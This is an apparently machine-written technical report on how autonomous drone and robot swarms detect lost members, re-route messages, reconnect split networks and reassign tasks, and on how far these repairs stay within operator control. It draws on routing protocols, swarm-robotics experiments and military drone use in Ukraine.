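# Self-repair in autonomous swarms and the limits of operator control

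## Swarms, operators and what counts as self-repair

A swarm is a group of machines, called members, that coordinate with one another towards a common goal without an operator steering each one. Most often they are drones or small ground robots. The operator is the person who gives the swarm its orders and limits, or the chain of command behind that person. Swarms lose members when batteries run down, radios fail or, in war, people shoot drones down. A well-designed swarm can often carry on because the remaining members route messages around the gap, move to restore broken links or take over the lost members' tasks. Engineers call this self-healing or self-repair.

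Self-repair is one of the main reasons to build a swarm. It also troubles diplomats and lawyers, because after a loss the surviving robots do things that nobody ordered at that moment. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), trace international concern about swarms to the robots' capacity to make decisions on their own, individually or as a group. Whether self-repair counts as a decision is disputed, and much depends on what a particular swarm computes when a member disappears and on what its operator ordered beforehand.

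### What makes a group a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli propose a working one, robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Size does little to define a swarm, since the experts they cite put the minimum anywhere from two robots to forty. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a European network of arms-control institutes, Verbruggen (2019) emphasizes communication and coordination within the group. Verbruggen calls an attack by many drones without them a "proto-swarm".

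Many drones flown individually are therefore not a swarm. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a preprogrammed path. If one such drone crashes, another crew may well cover its area, but people will have arranged this rather than the drones.

A pre-programmed formation is hard to tell from a swarm by eye. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, and an external computer commanded all of them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli put the drones' decision-making autonomy at "zero percent". They also mention a 2017 show in China whose 1,108 drones gained a reputation for "self-repair" and "independent thought" because one that fell out of step with the rest landed by itself. Such a landing removes a faulty drone but leaves a gap in the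 picture. A better test is to remove one member and see whether the others change what they do to keep the group's task going. Even this can mislead an observer on the ground, because show drones may steer around each other to avoid collisions without cooperating in anything else.

Some writers define a swarm much more narrowly. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, exclude light shows, groups that follow a leader drone, and a hundred drones under one person, and report that they have seen no true swarm anywhere. (Bates runs a company that sells the kind of software their definition requires.) Robert Tollast prefers to call current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. The British Army uses a looser definition. In 2026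 Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, quoted a brigadier who described true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups", and the Army's own test bed has eight drones. The broad definition is more useful here because how a repair works matters more than what the group is called, and a group with a leader drone can also repair itself in ways that raise the same questions.

### Four ways to organise a swarm

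In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) sorted swarms into four models, from most to least centralised, and Verbruggen uses the same four. The models differ sharply in how the loss of a member affects the swarm.

In a swarm with one leader, the leader receives the operator's order and gives every other member its task. Because the leader collects data from the whole group, it can find a good-enough plan quickly, and the operator can largely predict what the swarm will do. Losing an ordinary member does little harm, since the leader can reassign its work. Losing the leader can cripple the swarm, so designers set a rule for replacing it. For example, the surviving drone with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest might take over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that only members built to lead can do so, which means the swarm's resilience is limited by the share of its members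 that qualify.

In a hierarchy, squad leaders pass orders from the top to the rest of the swarm. If one squad leader fails, its own squad is at risk, but the others can continue. Orders take longer to arrive because they pass through more members, and the delay grows with the size of the swarm. Some newer designs let the robots rebuild the hierarchy themselves. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) builds on one of these, the "self-organising nervous system", in which robots form temporary chains of command without making the swarm depend on any single robot.

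Members can also decide among themselves, by voting on a plan or bidding for tasks in an auction. Losing any one member does not stop the process, and it can run over a weak radio link. But reaching agreement may take several rounds of messages, and each member has only local information. Verbruggen reports that people cannot readily perceive these exchanges while an agreement is forming, which leaves the operator unsure how close the swarm is to agreeing.

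In emergent coordination, each member of a swarm reacts to the members around it, as birds in a flock do. The members don't need to reach agreement, and some swarms send no messages, so they have no communications between members to jam. Coordination by sight can still fail. The Straits Times describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose wings come in different colours to mark each drone's place in a queue of targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may skip ahead in the queue, causing the drones behind to follow.

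Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from the members' interactions and is not written into any single member's rules. It makes the fourth model the hardest to certify because, as Verbruggen explains, engineers can verify every member against its specification without verifying the swarm.

Self-repair need not be emergent, however, and it may work better when designers write it into the swarm's rules. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) compares methods for filling the holes that lost members leave in a formation. In one method, members repel their neighbours, so survivors drift into a hole although the rule has nothing to do with holes. Another method draws survivors directly towards empty space. As losses rose from 10% to 50% of the swarm, coverage fell from 97.1% to 93.9% with attraction to empty space, and from 89.2% to 83.3% with repulsion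 alone.

Real designs mix these models, and a loss can move a swarm from one to another. Scharre thought that the best swarm would use a central planner while bandwidth lasted and decentralise when it ran out. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) considers a similar system, which starts centralised and falls back on self-organisation when conditions require it. An investigator who learns that a swarm "had a leader" still needs to find out whether it had one at the time of the repair.

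### Command, control and coordination

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish three layers of what is loosely called "controlling a swarm": command, control and coordination. Command is what people order, which may be a task such as searching an area and photographing what is there, a choice from a library of programmed behaviours, or a limit in space and time. Control is how the tasks are distributed, whether to one leader, to several squad leaders or to the whole swarm at once. Coordination is how the members carry out the tasks together, for instance by following a leader, voting or reacting to their neighbours. Scharre's four models span control and coordination, so one swarm can fit more than one model. For example, it can pass orders down a hierarchy while its members decide by auction who searches where.

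"Control" in this scheme mostly refers to software. Human control means the operator's ability to set what the swarm does, foresee its range of behaviour and intervene. Lawyers and diplomats disagree about how much of each ability the operator must have.

Self-repair changes a swarm's control and coordination but leaves its command the same. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli illustrate this boundary with Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones that a US military aircraft released in flight. Planners at first wanted a flight plan for each drone, but the drones worked out their own paths in the air, so the planners had to learn to request a "box" of airspace instead. The box is part of the command. If a drone fails and the others adjust their paths inside the box, the repair does not change the command. If the remaining drones left the box or adopted another goal, they would change the command itself,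 and calling that a repair would hide the change.

### The kinds of self-repair, in order

Self-repair is any change that a swarm makes by itself after a loss in order to keep working. The term covers neither mending hardware nor endurance, which *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* calls passive tolerance. Many experiments show only endurance: the swarm continues its mission with fewer robots, and the survivors do just what they would have done anyway.

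Before anything else, the survivors have to register that a member or a link has gone. The repairs then tend to come in this order:

1. **Re-routing.** Members send their messages by another path. This requires a mesh network, a radio network in which members pass on each other's messages, so that several paths can exist between two points.
2. **Reconnecting.** If no path remains, the network has split into groups that cannot reach each other, which engineers call a partition. Members move to bring the groups back into radio range.
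3. **Replacing a leader.** If the swarm has lost its leader, or the split has cut some members off from it, another member takes the role.
4. **Reassigning tasks.** Surviving members take over the tasks of the lost one.

The repairs come in this order because members cannot vote on a leader or bid for tasks until messages get through, though some swarms do several at once. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses a search-and-rescue task in a simulated disaster, where the surviving robots change both their roles and their positions to keep a line of communication between the base and the target. Swarms can also repair themselves after losses other than crashes. In an Indian trial that two companies described to Business Standard (*India tests edge-native drone swarms that adapt, decide and act*, 2026), one drone in a search team went home with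 a low battery and the others divided up its share of the area.

Later items on the list generally have larger consequences. Re-routing changes the path of some data, while reassignment changes what a machine does in the world, including perhaps which drone attacks in an armed swarm.

A swarm can also lose contact with its operator while every member is still flying. Each member then follows its lost-link rule, the behaviour that someone set in advance for this situation.

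### Choice, permission and the power to stop

People who argue about autonomous machines often treat an answer to one of three questions as an answer to all of them: whether the operator made a choice, permitted it beforehand, or could have stopped it.

An accident with drones that were not a swarm shows that an operator can permit an action without choosing it. On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones in a light show over Sydney's Darling Harbour went into emergency procedures, and drones dropped into the water near the crowd. Tomlin (2026), in *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not*, explains that show drones generally fly programmed paths and have preset responses for when their position data or communications become unreliable. The show's operator, SkyMagic, blamed a change in radio conditions that had made the drones' positions inaccurate, in a statement reproduced in Bored Panda's *Sydney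 Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet* (2026). No pilot chose those landings, but SkyMagic had permitted them by flying drones with that response installed. The pilots halted the fleet in mid-air and then sent the unaffected drones home, but this does not show whether a stop command can also hold up a drone that no longer has a reliable position.

This kind of permission is delegated authority, the set of actions that the operator has allowed the swarm to take without asking again. Most self-repair depends on it because the repair is meant to happen sooner than a person could act. Delegated authority can be wide or narrow, and an operator can grant it without having thought about every repair it covers. In another part of the Indian trial, drones that had found a target asked a person for approval and then coordinated the rest of the mission themselves. The person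 approved the target but did not decide which drone would do what, and the approval did not by itself guarantee anyone a chance to call the drones back.

A swarm can also be predictable but hard to influence, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate predictability and the operator's power to intervene as separate attributes. Swarms whose members draw on a library of programmed behaviours are fairly predictable, but they tend to leave the operator less influence once the mission is under way. Operators who can intervene may still do so badly. In Verbruggen's example, repeatedly ordering a partly broken-up swarm to join together can fragment it further, so an operator sometimes does better to wait.

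### Six drones over a valley

A small example lets the reader check claims about repair link by link. An operator at ground station G has sent six drones, A to F, to search a valley for a missing walker. Seven radio links connect the station and the drones: G–A, G–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, D–E and E–F.

```
      A ------- C
     /           \
    G             D ----- E ----- F
     \           /
      B --------
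```

The drones form a mesh network, so a picture taken by F reaches the operator only because other drones pass it on. D can reach G by a short path through B or a longer one through C and A. If B fails, the longer path remains and every surviving drone can still reach the operator. If D fails, the swarm splits in two. A, B and C can still reach G, but E and F can exchange messages only with each other.

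## Noticing a loss and re-routing messages

A drone rarely reports its own crash. Its neighbours can only detect that its regular messages have stopped, so self-repair starts with a rule for how long a drone must be silent before they treat it as lost.

### Hello messages and timers

Members of a mesh network broadcast short "hello" messages at regular intervals, and each member runs a timer for every neighbour. The timer restarts whenever a hello arrives. If it runs out, the member's software treats the link as lost. Clausen and Jacquet (2003), in *Optimized Link State Routing Protocol (OLSR)*, set out one such scheme. By default, a member sends a hello every 2 seconds and drops a neighbour 6 seconds after the last hello it received. Engineers can change both values, and two drones in one swarm can run different timers, so an investigator needs the settings that were actually in use. (OLSR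 began as an experimental specification. Clausen, Dearlove and colleagues (2014), in *The Optimized Link State Routing Protocol Version 2*, put its successor on the Internet's standards track.)

Radio links sometimes work in only one direction, so each hello also lists the neighbours its sender has recently received hellos from. If drone D receives a hello from drone B that lists D, D's software can treat the link as working in both directions.

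A drone flying at 15 metres per second when its radio fails can travel 90 metres in the 6 seconds its neighbours may take to react. If the drone crashes instead, the neighbours may fly that far before they react. The delay is shortest, about 4 seconds or 60 metres, when the drone fails just before its next hello message is due.

With a shorter timer, drones detect a loss sooner but raise more false alarms, because radios lose messages even between healthy drones. If each hello message independently has a 20% chance of failing to arrive, the chance that three in a row fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If each has a 50% chance of failing, that rises to 12.5%.

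Even at 0.8%, false alarms are frequent, because a new hello is due every 2 seconds. On average, the first run of three misses comes after 155 hellos, or a little over five minutes. The valley network from the previous section has seven links, and each can fail this way in either direction. If all of them were this poor, a false alarm would occur somewhere in the network about every 20 seconds.

*Ad hoc On-Demand Distance Vector (AODV) Routing* (Perkins, Belding-Royer and Das, 2003) sets quicker defaults for a different protocol. Each node sends a hello every second and treats a link as lost after 2 seconds without any message. The table compares the two protocols' defaults with a version of OLSR that waits longer before declaring a link lost, for links that carry only hellos.

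| Rule | Distance flown at 15 m/s | Average time to a false alarm if 20% of hellos fail | The same if 50% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AODV default: 2 missed, 1 s apart | 30 m | 30 seconds | 6 seconds |
| OLSR default: 3 missed, 2 s apart | 90 m | 5 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Patient OLSR: 5 missed, 2 s apart | 150 m | 2 hours 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

These sums treat each lost hello as independent, but hellos are often lost in bursts. A ridge can block several in a row, which makes false alarms more common than the table shows. Clausen and Jacquet describe an optional remedy in which software scores each link from 0 to 1, accepts it when the score rises above 0.8, and drops it only when the score falls below 0.3. This stops a borderline link from repeatedly going in and out of use. Some radios also report when a neighbour fails to acknowledge a message, so the software can detect a loss before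 the timer runs out.

### Why a silent drone looks like a dead one

Suppose D receives nothing from B for six seconds. B may have crashed, or its transmitter may have failed while it keeps flying and taking pictures. A ridge may also be blocking the signal between B and D, while the ground station, G, may still be receiving B well. D's software gets no hello in any of these cases, so no rule can distinguish them based on the silence alone.

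Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied how to detect crashed machines in computer networks where a message can take any length of time, so that a crashed machine looks the same as a very slow one. They proposed detectors that keep a list of machines suspected of having crashed. The rest of the system has to work properly even when some of those suspicions are false.

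Messages from other drones can help explain why B went silent. If G reports through A and C that it still receives B, D's software can rule out a crash. A drone returning home with a low battery can also send a message before it leaves. But if no drone receives B, the swarm cannot distinguish a crash from a radio failure in flight. A "neighbour lost" log entry therefore shows only that B's messages stopped arriving, and an investigator needs wreckage or B's own records to establish a crash.

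A false suspicion does little harm if the swarm only re-routes messages. The messages take another path for a while, and B's neighbours put it back on their lists when its hellos get through again. The same mistake does more harm if the swarm also reassigns B's tasks, because B may still be doing them.

### Finding another path

Many groups of drones have no alternative route for their messages. If they communicate only through a phone mast, they cannot route around its failure. *Innovation From Above* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, reports that people who fly several drones together still generally control them centrally over mobile networks. It also describes a decentralised mesh that one of Fraunhofer's institutes is developing.

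In an OLSR mesh, every member keeps a table of links. It learns the links to its neighbours and their neighbours from hellos, and those further away from other messages, which relay members send through the whole network every 5 seconds by default. From these links, each member calculates the path with the fewest hops (radio links) to every other member. For each path, it stores only the length and the next member along it. Before B's loss, D's entry for the ground station amounts to "G: send to B, two hops".

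If B crashes, the repair runs as follows:

1. D goes on sending pictures to B until the timer runs out or the radio reports a problem. Those pictures are lost unless other software sends them again.
2. D's software removes the link to B, together with the links it had learned from B's hellos.
3. It recalculates its paths from the links that remain. C and E are one hop away, and A and F are two. A's earlier messages, still in D's table, include a link from A to G, which puts G three hops away. The new entry amounts to "G: send to C, three hops".
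4. C was already reaching G through A, so it changes nothing. E still sends to D, and F still sends to E. F's path to G has grown from four hops to five, but F's pictures take the new path without any change to the next member in F's own table.
5. The ground station's timer for B runs out at about the same time. Its software then sends the operator's commands for D through A.

D recalculates its table without sending messages or needing other members' agreement. If D had crashed instead of B, the same calculation would have found no path from E and F to the station.

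### Routes kept ready and routes found on demand

Under OLSR, each member keeps a route to every other member it can reach, whether or not the route is in use. Under AODV, a member looks for a route only when it has something to send. It broadcasts a request that names the destination, and its neighbours pass the request on, each recording where it came from. When the request reaches the destination, or a member with a recent route to it, that member sends a reply back along the recorded steps.

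Suppose the valley drones used AODV and B crashed while F was sending pictures. D could report the broken route to F, which would have to search for a new one, or D could try a "local repair". In a local repair, D holds the waiting pictures, broadcasts a request for a route to G and receives the answer through C. Perkins and colleagues allow a cautious 40 milliseconds per hop, so three hops out and three back would take about a quarter of a second, which is less time than it would take to notice the loss.

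Perkins and colleagues observe that these repair attempts will "often be invisible to the originating node", here F. If the repaired path is longer than the old one, as it is in the valley, D should send a notice back, and F may then look for a better route. That notice goes to software, and neither protocol has a message for informing the operator of a repair, so the swarm's designers have to add a display or a log if operators are to see repairs.

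Keeping routes ready takes constant traffic, but a new path is often available as soon as the timer runs out. Searching on demand saves airtime when few members need to communicate, but it delays the first message. A loss that breaks many routes can also set off many searches at once. Clausen and Jacquet warn that these bursts can collide and trigger more repairs, though they were arguing for their own design.

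### What the software chose

After B crashed, D's software received nothing from it for six seconds and classed the link to B as unusable. It selected C to receive messages for G by counting hops. It did not determine why B had gone silent. No drone moved or took over B's part of the search, and the pictures still went to the same operator.

People chose the rules behind these results. Engineers decided that routes with fewer hops were better, and whoever configured the swarm set the timer. The operator permitted this kind of repair by flying a swarm that does it, but did not choose C as the relay.

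Choosing the path with the fewest hops can still have unwanted effects. Messages take a path with two poor links over one with three good links, and the loss of B puts extra traffic on C, which may be short of power. OLSR lets each drone set its willingness to relay from 0 to 7, and a drone can lower this value as its battery drains. If B were lost and C's value then fell to 0, drones D, E and F would have no path to the station, even though every surviving drone was still flying.

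*Autonomous Self-Healing UAV Swarms for Robust 6G Non-Terrestrial Networks* (Hegde, Kantheti and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-healing" for something simpler still. In its system, several receivers pool their copies of one signal to get a cleaner result, and if one becomes unavailable, the system continues without it. The receivers take turns as leader, and the leader chooses one of three ways to combine the copies, based on how many receivers have a good signal. The live tests used equipment on the ground. Two drones later collected data in flight, but the researchers processed it afterwards, so the flights did not show a swarm healing itself in the air.

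### Members that fail only in part

A hello timer catches members that fall silent, but not faulty members that keep transmitting. Clausen and Jacquet list one such fault that can harm their network, in which a member passes on control messages but not data. If C developed this fault after the loss of B, its hellos would keep arriving and D's table would show a working route, but F's pictures would be lost at C. AODV has a partial safeguard, since a member that sends a message to its neighbour can listen for the neighbour to retransmit it.

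Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured how partly failed robots affect a group that has to move together. Ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, had to reach an infrared beacon as a group. A single robot could not sense the beacon's direction, only whether the beacon's light reached it or another robot blocked it. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow. Any robot that had not needed to avoid another for 2.5 seconds turned towards its estimate of the group's centre. Together, these rules moved the group towards the beacon as long as at least five robots were working.

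Bjerknes and Winfield then made robots fail in two ways. A completely dead robot was just an obstacle. But a robot that had lost only its motors kept signalling, which drew the others back to it and anchored the group in place. The table gives the average time the rest of the group took to get clear, over ten runs for each case. The baseline is the time the group would have taken if the failure had not slowed it.

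| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 seconds (the group reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs) |

One dead robot delayed the group by about a minute, which is less than the normal variation between runs. One robot with failed motors delayed it by more than nine minutes. With two such robots, the group broke down completely in four of ten runs, and in the other six it left up to three healthy robots behind with the failed ones.

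Bjerknes and Winfield call this process of getting clear "swarm self-repair". By this report's definition, it is closer to endurance, because the healthy robots followed the same rules throughout.

In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, a larger swarm may be less safe despite having more robots to spare, because it takes longer to leave a failed robot behind. The speed of a swarm of N robots is proportional to 1/√N and its width to √N, so the time it needs to get clear is proportional to N. They estimated this time at 87.9 seconds per robot, based on the 879 seconds that ten robots needed.

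For 40 robots, that takes nearly an hour. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, four or five of the 40 will fail during that time. The model assumes that a swarm can cope with failures in at most 10% of its robots, or four out of 40, so this swarm has only a 50% chance of continuing to work. If the robots run for 24 hours on average instead of eight, the largest swarm with a 90% chance of continuing to work grows from about 20 robots to about 70.

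These limits are calculations, since the experiments never used more than ten robots. The eight-hour figure comes from other makes of robot, and the model assumes that every failure is the worst kind. The numbers do not apply to drones either, because a drone that loses its motors usually falls out of the group. A closer parallel would be a drone that hovers with faulty navigation while its neighbours keep adjusting their positions to it. Even so, adding drones will not keep a swarm working if faults occur faster than the group can deal with them.

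Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that robots need to detect and respond to faults in one another. They pointed to an earlier design, inspired by fireflies flashing together, in which working robots find a dead one and drag it away. They expected partial failures to be much harder to detect. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, took up that problem by giving robots internal models for checking one another's behaviour. O'Keeffe (2019), in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, added diagnosis, which earlier methods had left out, so that a swarm could identify the kind of fault.

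More recent work tries to act before a fault does harm. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) observes that many faults develop gradually, and compares early maintenance with waiting for a robot to fail. Early maintenance did as well or better in almost all the cases tested. All these methods detect faults from how a robot behaves rather than from its silence, so they introduce a new kind of false alarm in which a swarm may exclude a healthy robot for behaving unusually.

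### Relay drones over Ukraine

Re-routing can also extend a person's control over a machine. In autumn 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist, said that Russia was fitting long-range attack drones with mesh radios so that operators could steer them from Russian territory. He said that each drone also relays data for the others, and if one disappears, the data goes around it. Russia had practised for a year with light reconnaissance drones, he said. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which reported his account, said that by October Russian forces were using the method to hunt trains.

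Russia came to rely on it more after February 2026, when SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink terminals Russian forces had been using. The Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) describes chains that start at ground stations near the front line or the border and run from drone to drone. Video travels back along the chain to the operator, and commands travel out. Michael Bohnert, a RAND researcher, told the newspaper that this lets Russia operate drones two to four times as far away as a direct radio link would.

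On 29 September 2026, Russian forces released footage of a drone striking a business centre in Kyiv. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that a second drone circled overhead, filming and relaying the attacking drone's signal. He also believes that relays hidden on the ground in Kyiv helped guide a strike on the headquarters of Ukraine's security service, because no other drones of that type were in the air to pass on the signal. The head of a defence company told the Kyiv Independent that this was technically possible, but did not confirm that it happened.

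An operator steers the attacking drone, so these drones do not fit the definition of a swarm, at least on this evidence. Their radio network does repair itself. If one relay is lost and another path exists, the operator can still see the target and correct the drone's course. With a single fixed link, the same loss would leave the drone to do whatever it was programmed to do. The repair therefore lets a human keep making decisions until late in the attack. Those decisions may still be unlawful or inhumane, and Kyiv Independent describes these drones as hunting civilian infrastructure.

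Re-routing can keep an operator in contact with the swarm without preserving full control. Each additional relay adds delay and reduces the amount of data the link can carry, so an operator whose signal takes a longer path may see a poorer picture and steer less accurately.

Beskrestnov claimed that if Ukraine shot down 80% of the drones, the rest could still pass on data. That would depend on which drones survived as well as how many. If five of the six drones in the valley fail, the last one can reach the station only if it is A or B.

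## Reconnecting a split swarm and replacing its leader

When drone D crashes in the valley, some of the surviving drones have to fly closer together to reconnect E and F to the ground station, because no change to a routing table can restore the link. This is the first repair that moves the drones, and it takes them away from the ground they were searching.

### How close a network is to splitting

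Engineers often score a network by its algebraic connectivity. To calculate it, they write out a grid of numbers called the Laplacian matrix, with one row and one column for each member. Each member's own cell holds the number of links it has. The cell for two different members holds −1 if they share a link and 0 if they do not. For four members in a line, the grid is:

```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   2  -1   0
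 0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

Every such grid has characteristic numbers, called eigenvalues, one for each row. In this grid, they are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The smallest is always 0, and the second-smallest, here 0.586, is the algebraic connectivity.

Suppose each member starts with a different estimate of the wind speed and keeps adjusting it towards its neighbours' estimates. The score is the rate at which the slowest-fading disagreement dies away. If a fourth link joins the ends of the line to make a ring, the score rises to 2, and disagreement fades more than three times as fast. In a split network, the groups never agree with each other, so the score is 0.

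A line of four splits if it loses an inner member, and its score drops to 0. If it loses an end member instead, it becomes a line of three and its score rises from 0.586 to 1, even though the swarm has shrunk. A ring of four becomes a line of three, with a score of 1, whichever member it loses. A high score means the network is tightly linked, but the swarm may still be in the wrong place for its task.

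The valley network scores 0.382, counting the ground station as a member. Losing B leaves a line of six members that scores 0.268, and losing D reduces the score to 0.

Some control methods steer robots to keep this score high before anything fails. In *Swarm Relays*, Varadharajan, St-Onge and colleagues (2019) object that calculating it centrally works poorly for large swarms, while estimating it on the robots uses a lot of bandwidth and is sensitive to noise. A program can check only whether the network has split by following the links outward from one drone to find which others they reach. This is much quicker, but it can't warn of a split in advance.

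### What it costs to bring back E and F

Suppose each radio has a range of 1 km. E is 1.6 km from C, the nearest drone that can still reach the station, and F is 0.9 km behind E on the same line. E has to fly 600 m towards C to get back in range, which takes 40 seconds at 15 metres per second. F must follow by at least 500 m to stay connected to E. If F stays put, it loses contact once E has flown 100 m, less than seven seconds into the repair, so E should announce the move before it sets off.

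Both drones leave their search areas. If the missing walker is below F, the repair restores F's ability to send pictures but moves its camera away from the walker. If F stays, it may photograph the walker, but no one will see the picture until F flies home. Someone must have decided beforehand how much searching the swarm should give up to restore the network.

A longer flight can also make the network stronger. Suppose D was midway between C and E, 800 m from each, and E can reach B only from D's old position. E could stop as soon as it comes within radio range of C, or fly another 200 m to D's old position, where it can also reach B and restore the ring.

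| Repair | E flies | F flies at least | Time | Score afterwards | Drones whose loss would split the network again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 m | none | 0 | already split |
| E stops within range of C | 600 m | 500 m | 40 s | 0.268 | A, C or E |
| E takes D's place | 800 m | 700 m | 53 s | 0.697 | E |

After the last repair, the valley network scores higher than it did before the crash, even though the swarm has one fewer drone and E and F have moved further from their search areas. Software that optimized only the score would tend to bunch the drones together.

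*Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the trade-off as a formula. It takes a weighted sum of the longest distance any drone flies and the average distance, then subtracts a weighted reward for keeping drones apart. The drones must also end up in one network, stay inside a permitted flight region and keep a safe distance from the drones they are linked to. In the valley, both distance terms favour the 600 m repair, and the formula has no term that rewards a second path.

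To train their software, Jiao and colleagues turned these aims into eight penalties. Each extra piece of network adds a penalty of 10,000 points, while the average distance flown has a weight of 50. None of the penalties covers the task a drone abandons. The software keeps drones spread out, but it cannot account for F being over the most likely place to find the walker.

### Repair by fixed rules

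E cannot request C's position, because the message would have to cross the gap. The simplest rule is to fly towards a neighbour's last known position, or towards base. This can fail if the neighbour has moved, and E and C may miss each other if they both move without a common plan.

Varadharajan and colleagues avoid this by giving both sides the same path in advance. An operator picks a target and sets how many separate chains of robots should link it to the ground station. One robot, the worker, heads for the target while others line up behind it as relays. The worker calculates a path from a map and shares it. Each robot also keeps a list of the robots just ahead of and behind it.

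If a relay fails, the robot behind it moves forward along the path and the robot ahead moves back. Because both follow the same path, they come within range of each other without exchanging a message. If several relays in a row fail, the two robots at the edges of the gap do the same over a longer distance. Under this rule, C and E would fly toward each other, each covering 300 m in 20 seconds, provided C could go that far without losing contact with A. F would have to follow by only 200 m.

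The method depends on both sides having the same path. The worker can change the path when it finds an unmapped obstacle, but a change made after the split cannot reach the robots on the other side.

In simulation, Varadharajan and colleagues disabled up to five of six relays in a row, and each additional loss added 5% to their measure of recovery time. In other simulations, robots failed at random while the chain was forming. Losing up to 30% of them had no significant effect, but when 40% to 60% failed, the chain took longer to build and build times varied more.

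Varadharajan and colleagues then tested the system on real robots, using a team of seven wheeled robots, a team of six small flying robots, and a mixed team of three of each. All ten runs with each team produced a working chain that reached its target, taking an average of 100 seconds for the wheeled robots, 50 for the mixed team and 40 for the flying robots. Motion-capture cameras supplied the robots' positions. Four larger drones also flew outdoors with satellite positioning. The researchers report robot failures only in simulation, so the physical runs show that real robots can build the chain but not how well they would repair it.

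Under another family of rules, a neighbour moves into the lost drone's place, the next drone takes the neighbour's place, and so on down the line. Engineers call this cascaded movement, and the second repair in the table starts this way. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Level Damage-Aware Graph Learning for Resilient UAV Swarm Networks* that cascades work badly after heavy losses, because the flights get longer and the swarm covers less ground. But they did not include such a method in their own tests.

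A swarm can also repair its network without identifying a gap. In *Robust Geospatial Coordination of Multi-Agent Communications Networks Under Attrition*, Kent, Stefani and Plancher (2026) simulate drones that provide a radio network for moving teams such as firefighters. Artificial forces pull the drones together, push them apart when they get too close, and draw them towards a tree of lines that joins the teams to the base. When a drone is lost, its neighbours drift into the space. Any drone that loses contact flies towards base until it reconnects or is destroyed.

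Kent and colleagues report that teams stayed connected more than 99.9% of the time "despite substantial attrition". That figure counts only teams that the network had already reached once, and it comes from the easier settings. The hardest of these had 500 drones, each with a 1% chance of being lost at every step, which leaves about 67 drones after 200 steps. An older method achieved the same figure in that setting, so the result seems to be due more to the number of drones than to the new rule. With 50 drones and the same loss rate, the figure was 85.3%. With 500 drones and a 5% loss rate, it was 47.6%, but at that rate almost no drones remain for the second half of the run.

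The simplest fixed rule is for every surviving drone to fly towards the same meeting point until the network is reconnected. This needs no plan for where each drone goes, and it must eventually work if the drones keep flying. But the drone furthest from the meeting point can delay the repair, and the swarm ends up crowded together.

### Repair by learned methods

Researchers have trained neural networks to plan these movements instead. The software takes the drones' positions as a graph (points joined by links) and calculates a new position for each surviving drone. People still set the aim by choosing what training penalises. In Lin and colleagues' version, it penalises the time the slowest drone takes to reach its new position and each part of the network that remains disconnected.

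Earlier learned methods tended to pull drones towards whichever surviving group had the most links. Lin and colleagues changed the graph so that it links survivors only to lost drones, near or far, which steers each survivor towards the nearest damage instead. They also prove that, if the calculation runs for long enough, its answer approaches a single meeting point for the whole swarm. Their guarantee of reconnection therefore relies on the old rule of gathering at one point as a last resort.

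Each test of the method destroyed half of a simulated swarm at once, and was run 50 times for each swarm size. The drones flew at 10 metres per second, had a radio range of 120 metres and started at a density of 200 per square kilometre. The table compares the method with using a single meeting point.

| Drones before the loss | Meeting point: reconnected in time | Meeting point: average time | Learned method: reconnected in time | Learned method: average time |
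|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 2.0 s | 100% | 1.7 s |
| 100 | 100% | 11.0 s | 100% | 3.7 s |
| 200 | 98% | 22.9 s | 100% | 5.2 s |
| 500 | 88% | 46.7 s | 100% | 18.1 s |
| 1,000 | 50% | 90.1 s | 100% | 32.6 s |

With 200 drones, the method also took about 16 seconds less than the two best earlier learned methods, a cut of roughly 75%.

These times are short partly because the gaps are small. At 10 metres per second, a 5.2-second repair moves a drone at most 52 m, whereas E has to fly 600 m. The times also exclude the calculation done before the drones fly. The meeting-point failures are less serious than they look. Drones that all fly to one spot eventually come within range of each other, so these runs must have hit the time limit, which was about 112 seconds for 1,000 drones.

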